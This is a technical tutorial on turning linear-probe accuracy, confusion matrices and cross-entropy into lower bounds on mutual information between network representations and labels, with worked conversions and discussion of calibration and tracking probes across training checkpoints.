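# Estimating mutual information from linear probe accuracy, and tracking what a network represents during training

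## What a linear probe measures and why mutual information is estimated indirectly

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to measure how well they predict some property of the input. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Probes are now routine in the study of language models, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) calls the linear probe the field's default instrument.

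A probe accuracy of 80% is closer to chance when a property has two equally likely values than when it has fifty. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a network of ordinary size, but a probe gives a lower bound. Repeating the measurement on copies of the network saved during training shows how the amount of information a simple classifier can extract changes as the network learns.

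### Representations, labels and probes

A neural network processes its input X in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a chosen layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form the representation Z. In a language model, a network that predicts text, every layer produces such a list for each word or piece of a word, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries.

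*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) discusses the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The word "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second, and only the surrounding words show which it is. A word's part of speech can serve as the label, Y. To find out whether the third layer of a language model distinguishes the two uses, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, stores the third layer's numbers for each word, and pairs them with the part-of-speech tag a human annotator chose for that word.

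The probe then learns to predict the tag from the numbers. For each of the C possible tags it computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

q(y | z) = exp(w_y · z + b_y) / Σ_k exp(w_k · z + b_k)

With 768 activations and 17 tags, the probe has 13,073 adjustable numbers, compared with millions or billions in the network. Fitting changes only the weights w and the constants b. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the probe's accuracy measures whether the structure that separates the classes is linearly accessible in the representation. The network itself may not use that structure.

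Training a network adjusts its weights many thousands of times, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is typical of current practice. It trains a separate probe for every layer of a language model and repeats this across the checkpoints of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from raw text.

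### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label with probabilities p(y) it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y)

If "blind" is an adjective half the time and a verb half the time, the label entropy H(Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin flip. If it is an adjective nine times in ten, H(Y) drops to 0.47 bits because the label is easier to predict. For C equally likely classes, H(Y) is log2 C bits.

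Conditional entropy, H(Y|Z), is the uncertainty that remains on average after one has seen the representation. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Suppose the two uses are equally common, so the label has 1 bit of entropy, and the representation takes only two values. The word is an adjective with probability 0.9 when the representation takes the first value, and a verb with probability 0.9 when it takes the second. In both cases 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the representation supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label.

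This calculation used the true probabilities, but a probe provides only estimates of them, q. Cross-entropy measures how good these estimates are by averaging −log2 q(y|z) over real pairs of representation and label. If a probe gives the more likely class a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.52 bits. The excess over 0.47 bits comes from the probe's incorrect probabilities and can never be negative. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives 0.48 bits, a little under the true 0.53.

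I(Y;Z) cannot exceed H(Y), because the conditional entropy of a discrete label cannot be negative. For a two-class label, I(Y;Z) is therefore at most 1 bit, however large the network. Mutual information is symmetric, so when Z is also discrete, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed H(Z) either, and the limit is the smaller of the two entropies. The background section of *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) gives the larger entropy as the limit instead. That inequality is true but nearly useless, because a representation typically has far more entropy than a label with a few classes. The paper's plots correctly use H(Y) as the ceiling.

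### Why a decoder's success gives a lower bound

The label, the input, the representation and the probe's guess Ŷ form a chain:

Y → X → Z → Ŷ

The network computes Z from X without seeing the label, and the probe computes its guess from Z without seeing X or Y. The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing a variable cannot increase its information about another. Along this chain it gives

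I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

The second step holds because the guess Ŷ is computed from Z, so Z and Ŷ together provide the same information about Y as Z alone, which is I(Y;Z). This joint information also equals I(Y;Ŷ) plus whatever Z adds once Ŷ is known, and that addition is zero or more. So I(Y;Z) is at least I(Y;Ŷ).

Any information a decoder's guesses give about the labels of new examples must therefore come from Z, whether the decoder is linear or nonlinear, good or bad. A small change to the example shows how the bound can fall below the true mutual information. Suppose the representation determines the label for half of the words and leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two classes for the other half. A probe that picks the likelier class is still right 90% of the time, and if its errors fall evenly on the two classes, its guesses still contain 0.53 bits about the label. The representation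 now contains 0.64 bits. The guesses lose the other 0.11 bits because they don't show which labels are certain and which are only likely.

A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. The probe also has to be tested on new examples, because a probe that has memorised its training set has had direct access to those labels, and the chain no longer describes it.

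By the same theorem, information about the label can only stay level or fall with depth, because each layer works only on the output of the one before. Probe accuracy, however, often rises with depth. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) placed probes through ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers had rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only in the photograph.

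Pimentel and colleagues assume that a language model never gives exactly the same vector to two different words-in-context, which is a mild assumption when vectors consist of real numbers. The sentence can then in principle be recovered from the vectors, so they contain exactly as much information about the part of speech as the sentence did. The same would be true of a network with random weights, provided it keeps its inputs distinct, and a plot of the true I(Y;Z) over training would then be a flat line. The underlying reason, according to *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), is that the relationship between representation and label may be arbitrarily complex without directly affecting the conditional entropy. So a rise in a probe's curve probably reflects a change in how much information a linear decoder can extract, which is a form of what the literature calls usable information.

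### Why nobody computes the mutual information directly

Computing I(Y;Z) requires the true probability of each label at every possible value of the representation, but researchers have only a sample. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) states that an ideal probe would report the mutual information, which is intractable because the true conditional distribution is unknown.

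Mutual information can be estimated by counting when the representation has only one or two dimensions. The method divides the space of representations into cells, counts the labels in each cell, and applies the formula to the counts. With 768 dimensions, cutting each in half produces 2^768 cells, a number with 232 digits, while a large probing dataset may have a million examples. Almost every occupied cell then holds one example and therefore one label, so the formula gives almost no remaining uncertainty about the label, even if the labels have been shuffled at random.

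Coarser cells do not solve the problem, because the estimate for the same data changes with cell size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 points in four equally likely classes, so that H(Y) is 2 bits. Cells larger than the distance between the clusters put most points together and give an estimate near zero, while very small cells give nearly the full 2 bits. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026), a study of networks whose layers train separately, describes estimation in high dimensions as notoriously hard. It applies the counting approach to a single summary number per layer. When it considers more than one number per layer, it relies partly on lower bounds from linear probes.

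With a probe, we avoid the counting by assuming a simple form for the relationship between z and y and testing it on held-out examples. If the assumption is wrong, the expected bound is looser but still holds.

A probe for a label can help estimate I(Y;Z), the information a representation carries about the label, but not I(X;Z), the information it carries about the whole input. With a finite set of classes, I(Y;Z) is at most H(Y), which is finite. Geiger reports that for continuous inputs and many common kinds of layer, I(X;Z) is infinite in any network without randomness. If the dataset is instead treated as the full set of possible inputs, I(X;Z) usually equals the logarithm of the number of examples throughout training, which is 15.6 bits for 50,000 images. Estimates of I(X;Z) do change during training, and they have been used in a long dispute over whether networks compress their inputs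 as they train, but they often track the geometry of the representations instead.

### Where the practice began

Researchers trained classifiers on learned representations before the method had a settled name. *Probing Classifiers*, a survey by Belinkov (2021), traces the idea to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one for each word). The term "linear classifier probes" comes from Alain and Bengio. They fitted a softmax classifier to each layer by minimising cross-entropy, without letting the probes affect the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same machine. Information theory influenced the method from the start, since they say the idea came from thinking about how information passes from layer to layer, but they reported most results as error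 rates. They also fitted probes at four points in the two-week training of the image classifier Inception v3, an early example of using probes to track a network during training.

Belinkov's (2018) doctoral thesis on translation and speech recognition networks explicitly links the probe's loss to mutual information. Because the label entropy H(Y) does not depend on the probe, Belinkov argues, minimising cross-entropy "attempts to maximize the mutual information" between representation and label. However, I(Y;Z) is fixed once the network is frozen, so training the probe cannot change it. Training instead raises H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, which is lower than I(Y;Z) unless the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Belinkov also treats the cross-entropy as an unbiased estimate of H(Y|Z), but in expectation it is an upper bound. Pimentel and colleagues later wrote the relation as an inequality.

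### The steps of the task

1. Choose the label, and define it with care. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they told the player's own pieces from the opponent's with 99%.
2. Choose the probe. A linear one is the usual start, partly because its fitting problem is convex, which means that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A more flexible probe may come closer to I(Y;Z).
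3. Fit the probe on one part of the data, with the network frozen, and score it on another part.
4. Convert the score to bits. The error rate gives one lower bound on I(Y;Z) and the cross-entropy gives another.
5. Check the result against baselines. An accuracy of 87.8%, to take the figure in Belinkov's survey, means little alone. Useful comparisons include always guessing the commonest class, a probe on a network with random weights, and a probe trained on scrambled labels.
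6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at each checkpoint with the same examples, labels and probe settings, and plot the bits against the amount of training.

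## Converting probe accuracy into a lower bound in bits

A probe that labels 80% of new examples correctly has an error rate e of 0.2. Two inequalities convert e into a lower bound in bits. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the label can remain given the probe's guess, and the data processing inequality extends the result from the guess to the representation. The calculation requires only e, the number of classes C and the label entropy H(Y).

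### Fano's inequality step by step

Someone who sees the guess Ŷ and wants the true label Y could ask whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other C − 1 classes is the true one. The inequality comes from adding up the uncertainty in the two answers. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the proof in this order:

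1. Let E be 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. Y and Ŷ together determine E, so including E adds no uncertainty: H(Y|Ŷ) = H(Y,E|Ŷ).
2. Split the joint uncertainty into two parts: H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|Ŷ,E).
3. Knowing the guess cannot raise the average uncertainty about E, so H(E|Ŷ) ≤ H(E). E equals 1 with probability e, so H(E) is the binary entropy h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e).
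4. When the guess is right, no uncertainty about the label remains. When it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, C − 1 classes remain, and their entropy is at most log2(C − 1). So H(Y|Ŷ,E) ≤ e log2(C − 1).

Together the steps give H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log2(C − 1). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(Y;Ŷ), and since I(Y;Z) is at least I(Y;Ŷ),

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log2(C − 1)

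The right-hand side is the accuracy bound.

None of the steps depends on how the probe makes its guess. Scarlett and Cevher allow the guess to be made by any method, even at random, and *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) states the inequality for any function that maps an observation to a guess. Other accounts use the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, write the inequality that way and then substitute the error rate of a real classifier. The substitution is safe for a probe that beats chance. The two subtracted terms grow with e until e reaches (C − 1)/C, the error rate of random guessing, so a less accurate probe gives a smaller bound than the best classifier would.

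The bound can be lower than I(Y;Z) for three reasons. The probe's guesses of some classes may be more reliable than its guesses of others, which step 3 ignores. Its errors may fall mostly on one or two classes, while step 4 allows for an even spread. The guess may also omit information that the representation contains, as in the earlier example, where the guesses gave 0.53 bits and the representation 0.64.

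### Worked conversions

For two balanced classes, H(Y) is 1 bit and log2(C − 1) is zero, so the bound is 1 − h(e). At 90% accuracy this is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example. At 99% it is 0.92 bits, still 0.08 bits below the maximum of 1 bit.

With ten balanced classes and 80% accuracy, the label entropy is 3.32 bits, h(0.2) is 0.72 and 0.2 × log2 9 is 0.63. The bound is 1.97 bits. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table, in bits, for balanced classes:

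| Accuracy | 2 classes | 10 classes | 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.97 | 3.80 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.54 | 4.61 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 3.21 | 5.51 |
| Label entropy | 1 | 3.32 | 5.64 |

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to more than thirteen times as many bits with fifty classes as with two. Zheng and Benjamini mention a simpler correction for the number of classes, from a 2016 meta-analysis of brain imaging, which subtracted chance accuracy from measured accuracy and divided the result by chance. They point out that no theory supports this formula. It gives 80% accuracy a score of 0.6 with two classes and 39 with fifty.

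The bound rises slowly when accuracy is near chance and faster as accuracy approaches 100%. For two balanced classes, an increase from 50% to 60% adds 0.03 bits, while an increase from 89% to 99% adds 0.42 bits. Plotting the same checkpoints in bits instead of accuracy therefore makes the early part of the curve flatter and the late part steeper.

Many texts print a shorter version of the inequality for balanced classes, (1 − e) log2 C − 1. It replaces h(e) with its maximum of 1 bit and C − 1 with C. For ten classes at 80% accuracy, it gives 1.66 bits instead of 1.97. For two classes it is never above zero, and Scarlett and Cevher advise using the full version in that case.

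A calculation in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on the formula. The paper studies image classifiers whose training data an attacker has altered. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some images and relabels them as one target class, so that the trained network later gives that label whenever the pattern appears. The dataset, CIFAR-10, has ten equal classes. Moving 10% of every class to the target class leaves shares of 0.19 for the target and 0.09 for each of the others. The label entropy is then 2.266 nats, matching the paper's value. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.443 bits. At the network's accuracy of 80%, subtracting the formula's two terms, 0.5004 and 0.4394 nats, leaves 1.326 nats, or 1.91 bits, which also matches the paper.

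Liu and colleagues used the bound to test a different estimator, a neural network trained to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Its estimate of the mutual information between the images and the network's output was about 1.9 nats, well above the bound of 1.326 nats. This is a weak test, because any estimate above the bound would have passed. The units are also easy to confuse, because the bound is about 1.91 bits, almost the same number as the estimate in nats.

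The test is more useful when an estimate fails it. Geiger describes a study that estimated about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of a digit classifier and also claimed an accuracy of 96.93%. With ten roughly equal classes, that accuracy requires at least 3.03 bits. Geiger concludes that either badly chosen settings or too little data made the estimate poor.

### Skewed classes and accuracy near chance

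The accuracy bound works badly when one class dominates. Suppose three classes have shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so that H(Y) is 0.516 bits. A probe that always guesses the most common class is right 90% of the time, but its guesses provide no information about the class. Its bound is 0.516 − 0.469 − 0.1 × log2 2 = −0.053 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so this bound is correct but uninformative.

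The bound is 0.053 bits below zero because step 4 uses a full bit of uncertainty between the two remaining classes. One of them is nine times as common as the other, so the actual uncertainty is 0.469 bits, and using that figure would give a bound of exactly zero. With these class shares, the accuracy bound is positive only when the probe's accuracy exceeds about 91.2%. A probe with lower accuracy may still have detected information about the class.

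Scarlett and Cevher recommend a different inequality for such cases. Let a be the probe's accuracy, and let a0 be the accuracy one would expect after shuffling the probe's guesses at random among the examples. To calculate a0, multiply each class's share of the labels by its share of the guesses and add up the products. Then

I(Y;Ŷ) ≥ a log2(a/a0) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − a0))

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability a0. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when a equals a0 and positive otherwise. For the majority guesser, a and a0 are both 0.9, so the bound is zero, as it should be. With balanced labels, a0 is always 1/C, and the formula becomes Fano's.

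This version also explains why the accuracy bound for balanced classes is positive when accuracy is below chance. With two classes, 40% accuracy yields the same 0.03 bits as 60%. If 40% is the probe's true accuracy, the information is real, because reversing the guesses would give 60% accuracy. A ten-class probe that is always wrong still rules out one class per example, which provides 0.15 bits.

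On a finite test set, a useless probe's accuracy fluctuates around chance. With 100 test examples and two balanced classes, such a probe will often score 45% or 55%, and both scores convert to 0.007 bits. Averaging over layers or repeated runs does not remove the error, because upward and downward fluctuations both raise the bound. A curve over checkpoints could therefore start slightly above zero before the network has learned anything. The remedy is to convert a lower confidence limit on the accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, and to report zero when that limit does not exceed chance.

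### Using the whole confusion matrix

Accuracy reduces the probe's results to one number. A confusion matrix keeps more of them: it is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the probe guessed each class. Dividing the counts by the number of test examples gives the joint distribution of label and guess, and the mutual information follows directly:

I(Y;Ŷ) = Σ P(y,ŷ) log2 [P(y,ŷ) / (P(y) P(ŷ))]

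The data processing inequality guarantees that I(Y;Ŷ), the mutual information between the label and the probe's prediction, does not exceed I(Y;Z). Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on I(Y;Ŷ), so calculating I(Y;Ŷ) directly gives a lower bound on I(Y;Z) that is at least as tight.

Suppose a probe predicts four equally common labels: noun, proper noun, verb and auxiliary verb. It always distinguishes the two noun classes from the two verb classes but chooses at random within each pair. Its accuracy is 50%, so the accuracy bound is 2 − 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits. The mutual information computed from the confusion matrix is exactly 1 bit, because the guess always identifies the correct pair. The accuracy bound is lower because it must also hold when errors are spread over all three wrong classes, whereas every error here falls on the other class in the correct pair.

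The matrix also helps with skewed classes. Here is a possible result for 1,000 examples with the shares used above:

| True class | Guessed A | Guessed B | Guessed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (900 examples) | 860 | 40 | 0 |
| B (90 examples) | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| C (10 examples) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The probe in the table is right 900 times, as often as a probe that always guesses A. The accuracy bound is −0.053 bits for both. For the probe in the table, the inequality based on shuffled guesses gives 0.025 bits and the full matrix gives 0.077 bits. Both methods give zero for the probe that always guesses A. Two probes with the same accuracy can therefore reveal different amounts of information, and the difference is visible only in the pattern of their errors.

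According to Zheng and Benjamini, Treves first proposed this lower bound in 1997, and it later became common in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to recognize what a person is looking at. In small samples the estimate is biased upward, because random variation in the cells of the table looks like dependence between label and guess. For a useless probe tested on N examples, the bias is roughly (C − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits, or 0.06 bits with ten classes and 1,000 examples. The number of cells grows with the square of C, so the accuracy bound may be safer when the label has many classes and the test set is modest.

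Even the full matrix leaves out how confident the probe was in each guess. The cross-entropy bound uses the probe's probabilities, so it can recover some of that information. Accuracy and the cross-entropy estimate need not rise and fall together. Choi and colleagues prove that accuracy confines the estimate to a range, but they call the relation quite loose in theory.

### Why low accuracy does not limit the information

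Other inequalities run in the opposite direction and give an upper limit on the information from an error rate. The error rate in them is the Bayes error, e*. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, present the two-class case while studying methods that score how much each pixel matters to an image classifier. For two balanced classes,

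1 − h(e*) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ 1 − 2e*

The upper limit comes from a 1970 paper by Hellman and Raviv. Rong and colleagues credit the lower limit to a 2016 master's thesis by Meyen.

Both limits come from considering one value of the representation at a time. At a value z where the best classifier is right with probability a(z), the remaining uncertainty about the label is h(a(z)), so z contributes 1 − h(a(z)) bits. The mutual information is the average of these contributions. The function 1 − h(a) curves upwards from 0 at a = 0.5 to 1 at a = 1, so its average is never below its value at the average accuracy, which gives the lower limit. The function also never rises above 2a − 1, the straight line between its endpoints, which gives the upper limit.

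If the best classifier is right 90% of the time, the representation carries between 0.53 and 0.8 bits of information about the label. It carries 0.53 bits if every value of the representation leaves a 90% chance of one label and a 10% chance of the other. It carries 0.8 bits if the representation determines the label for 80% of examples and leaves even odds for the other 20%, where guessing is right half the time and brings total accuracy to 90%. If a representation carries half a bit, the best classifier's accuracy is between 75% and about 89%.

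Meyen's limit does not improve on the accuracy bound for a probe, because the full version of Fano's inequality with C = 2 is also 1 − h(e), and Scarlett and Cevher print it in that form. Rong and colleagues describe Meyen's limit as tighter than those in the literature, which is true of the shortened versions of Fano's inequality. Those versions can be useless for two classes.

The Hellman–Raviv upper limit does not apply to a linear probe's error rate e, which is at least e* and usually larger. As a result, 1 − 2e may be far below the true upper limit 1 − 2e*. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on whether they match. The two numbers determine the label, so I(Y;Z) is 1 bit and e* is zero. No straight boundary classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, and a linear probe fitted by cross-entropy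 on enough data gives both classes a probability of one half everywhere, so its error is 0.5. Putting that error into the Hellman–Raviv formula would give an upper limit of 0 bits, even though the representation contains 1 bit of information about the label.

Low probe accuracy therefore never gives an upper bound on I(Y;Z). Deriving an upper bound from an error rate would require knowing that no classifier could do better, and testing more classifiers cannot establish that. Geiger similarly points out that a network may classify badly even when one of its layers contains all the available information about the label, for instance because a narrow later layer stops the information from getting through.

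### The ceiling at log2 C and a way past it

Even a perfect probe gives an accuracy bound of only H(Y), which is at most log2 C for C classes. This limit is appropriate for a label with a fixed set of classes, since I(Y;Z) can't exceed H(Y) either. But when the classes are a small sample from a larger set, the bound can greatly underestimate the information about that larger set. For example, a researcher might show a person 20 photographs and train a classifier to recognize from brain activity which one the person saw. A perfect score gives log2 20 = 4.32 bits, but the brain's response to photographs in general may contain much more information about them.

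Zheng and Benjamini's method for this situation treats the photographs as random draws from a large population and estimates the information about the whole population. In the notation used here, the photograph is the input X and the response is the representation Z, so the method estimates I(X;Z), not I(Y;Z).

The experimenter draws k inputs at random, records many responses to each, and trains a classifier to tell which of the k inputs produced a response. The theory concerns the Bayes error averaged over all possible draws of k inputs. As the number of dimensions grows, under certain assumptions, this average error approaches π_k(c), where c = √(2 I(X;Z)) with the information in nats, and

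π_k(c) = 1 − ∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here z is the variable of integration, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The formula assumes that the classifier gives each input a normally distributed score, with mean c for the correct input and mean zero for each of the k − 1 others. The classifier errs when one of the others scores highest. More information means a larger c and fewer errors. The estimate is c²/2, using the value of c that matches the observed error rate.

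For k = 2, the estimate is the square of Φ⁻¹(1 − e), in nats. If a classifier distinguishes pairs of random inputs with 90% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the estimate is 1.64 nats, or 2.37 bits. Fano's inequality gives 0.53 bits for the same accuracy, and at most 1 bit for any accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the estimate rises to 7.8 bits.

All of the extra bits depend on the assumptions. As the number of dimensions grows, I(X;Z) must approach a finite limit, and the log-probabilities of the responses under the different inputs must become jointly normal. For mismatched pairs of an input x and a response z, log[p(x,z)/(p(x)p(z))] must also become normal, and for any one response, its values for two different inputs must become uncorrelated. These conditions are plausible when many independent components each contribute a little information, and Zheng and Benjamini show that they hold for certain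 Gaussian and logistic models.

In a simulation that met the conditions, with ten input dimensions, ten binary responses and 20 classes, the true information ranged from 0 to 4 nats. The Fano and confusion-matrix estimates levelled off near the ceiling of 3.0 nats, while the new estimate stayed close to the truth but was slightly too high at the top of that range. In another run, with only three dimensions and a true value of 0.8 nats, a simple estimator that used no classifier performed best, and Zheng and Benjamini call their method ineffective in that case.

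When the assumptions fail, the estimate may be too high or too low, so it is no longer a lower bound. Having many activations does not guarantee that the assumptions hold, because the activations may vary along only a few directions. Zheng and Benjamini suggest repeating the estimate with different numbers of classes, k. If the estimate rises or falls steadily with k, the method does not suit the data. The method also requires randomly sampled classes, and they give three species of iris as an example of a fixed set that cannot be treated as a random sample. Finally, the classifier should be close to optimal, which nobody can verify in practice. The number of test examples needed also grows exponentially with the mutual information, because errors become rare.

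The method is also hard to apply to an ordinary neural network. A brain responds a little differently each time it sees the same photograph, but a network without randomness produces identical activations every time. The classifier would therefore make no errors as long as the k inputs have different activations, and the estimate would be infinite. For continuous inputs, the true I(X;Z) is also infinite in most such networks, but an infinite estimate can't be used to compare checkpoints. The method makes more sense if the input can still vary once the randomly drawn item is fixed. For example, a researcher could draw 20 words from a large vocabulary, run many sentences containing each word through a language model, and train a probe to identify the word from a later layer's activations. If the result stays stable as the number of words changes, it would estimate how much information the layer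 carries about word identity across the vocabulary.

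## Converting the probe's cross-entropy into a tighter bound

Unlike an error rate, cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe was in each guess. Subtracting the probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples from the label entropy gives the cross-entropy bound:

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log2 q(Y|Z)]

Here E is the average over real pairs of representation and label. The resulting bound can be well above the accuracy bound from Fano's inequality, but it can fall below zero if the probe's probabilities are badly wrong.

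### The Barber–Agakov derivation

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, derived this inequality for noisy communication channels, where a receiver tries to recover a message from a distorted signal. In probing, the label plays the part of the message and the representation plays the part of the signal. Write p(y|z) for the true probability of label y at representation z. The derivation then runs as follows:

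1. Split the loss on one example: −log2 q(y|z) = −log2 p(y|z) + log2 [p(y|z)/q(y|z)].
2. Average over all pairs. The first term becomes H(Y|Z). At a fixed z, the average of the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution p(·|z) and the probe's distribution q(·|z), written D(p‖q).
3. Subtract the total from H(Y), and use H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Y;Z).

The result is an equation:

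H(Y) − E[−log2 q(Y|Z)] = I(Y;Z) − E[D(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))]

The divergence is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, which gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) ≤ 0. The left side of the equation therefore cannot exceed I(Y;Z), and it falls short by exactly the average divergence. For the earlier probe that predicted 0.8 where the true probability was 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 log2(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log2(0.1/0.2) = 0.053 bits, which accounts for the difference between the true 0.53 bits and the probe's 0.48.

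The entropy in the formula must be that of the label alone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which applies the bound to models that score a language model's answers, describes this term as the joint entropy of both variables. For discrete variables, the joint entropy is usually larger than the label's entropy, so using it could make the inequality fail. The paper's proof uses the correct term.

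*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) derives an upper bound of the same kind, whose gap is the divergence in the opposite direction, D(q‖p). Calculating it requires the true joint density of representation and label, which nobody knows for a neural network, whereas the lower bound requires only the probe's predictions and H(Y).

### Where the gap comes from

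A linear probe models the log-ratio of any two class probabilities as a linear function of the activations. This is exact if the activations in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance. If the covariances differ, the true log-ratio has quadratic terms, which a linear probe can't match even with unlimited data. The part of the gap caused by this mismatch is I(Y;Z) minus the usable information for linear decoders, which is H(Y) minus the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. In the earlier example of two numbers whose label depends on whether they match, this gap is the full 1 bit.

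A probe fitted to a finite sample also performs worse than the best linear probe. If the linear form is right and the probe has no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its expected excess cross-entropy on new data is roughly k/(2N ln 2) bits, where k is the number of free parameters and N the number of training examples. The earlier part-of-speech probe has 13,073 parameters, but only 12,304 are free, because adding the same weights to every class doesn't change the predictions. The expected excess is about 0.09 bits with 100,000 training words and about 0.009 bits with a million. The approximation breaks down when N is close to k.

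Poor calibration also widens the gap. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the examples for which it predicts "verb" with probability 0.8 are verbs 80% of the time. Let Q stand for the complete list of probabilities that the probe outputs for an example. Because Q depends only on Z, the gap splits exactly into two parts:

gap = [I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Q)] + E[D(p(·|Q) ‖ Q)]

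The bracketed term is the information about the label that the representation contains and the probe's output does not. The last term is the miscalibration, the divergence between the true label frequencies at a given output and the output itself. A researcher can remove the miscalibration by replacing each output with a better probability, without extracting anything new from the representation. A small training sample usually increases both terms, because the probe learns a worse direction and becomes overconfident.

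*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) looks for the individual activations in word representations that encode grammatical properties such as number and case. One of the probes it compares fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations of each class. This probe's estimate of mutual information sometimes fell as it used more activations, and could even become negative. Extra activations can never reduce the true mutual information, so the fall must come from the probe. Accuracy suffered less, which the paper attributes to accuracy being insensitive to the probe's confidence.

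*Flexible vs QDA trainer*, an informal and undated experiment log, reports the same pattern for the same type of probe. For English number (singular or plural), the estimate from the full 768 activations was strongly negative, while accuracy was unaffected. But with only a few activations, the Gaussian probe gave a tighter bound than the linear one.

Cross-entropy is also more useful than accuracy when one class is common. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), probes on Latin words averaged slightly over 65% accuracy across grammatical attributes. Always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the information estimate was roughly zero.

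### Calibration and the comparison with accuracy

Several probes can have the same accuracy and very different cross-entropies. All the probes in this table classify two balanced classes with 90% accuracy, so the accuracy bound is 0.53 bits for each of them:

| Probability the probe gives its chosen class | Cross-entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every example | 0.469 | 0.53 |
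| 1 on half the examples, 0.8 on the rest | 0.361 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 on every example | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 on every example | 1.329 | −0.33 |

As in the earlier example, the second-row probe is always right when it is certain and right 80% of the time otherwise. Its cross-entropy bound recovers the 0.11 bits lost by using only the guesses. The third-row probe makes the same guesses as the first-row probe, but its loss is almost 10 bits on each error, and it is wrong on a tenth of the examples.

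For a calibrated probe, the cross-entropy bound is always at least as high as the accuracy bound. The miscalibration term is zero, so the cross-entropy bound equals I(Y;Q). The probe's guess Ŷ depends only on Q, so by the data processing inequality I(Y;Q) is at least I(Y;Ŷ), which is at least the accuracy bound. This ordering is not guaranteed for an uncalibrated probe, but the cross-entropy bound may still be higher if the miscalibration is mild.

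Recalibrating a probe is legitimate because the derivation allows any q, which Barber and Agakov call an "arbitrary variational distribution". Any rule that turns a representation into probabilities will do, provided it was fixed before anyone looked at the test labels. A common method is to divide all the probe's scores by one number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. For the probe that always predicts 0.999, a temperature of 3.14 lowers the prediction to 0.9 and raises the bound from 0.002 to 0.53 bits. The rescaled scores are still linear in the activations, so the probe is still linear. With skewed classes, refitting the constants b also helps, because a high temperature alone pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities instead of the class frequencies.

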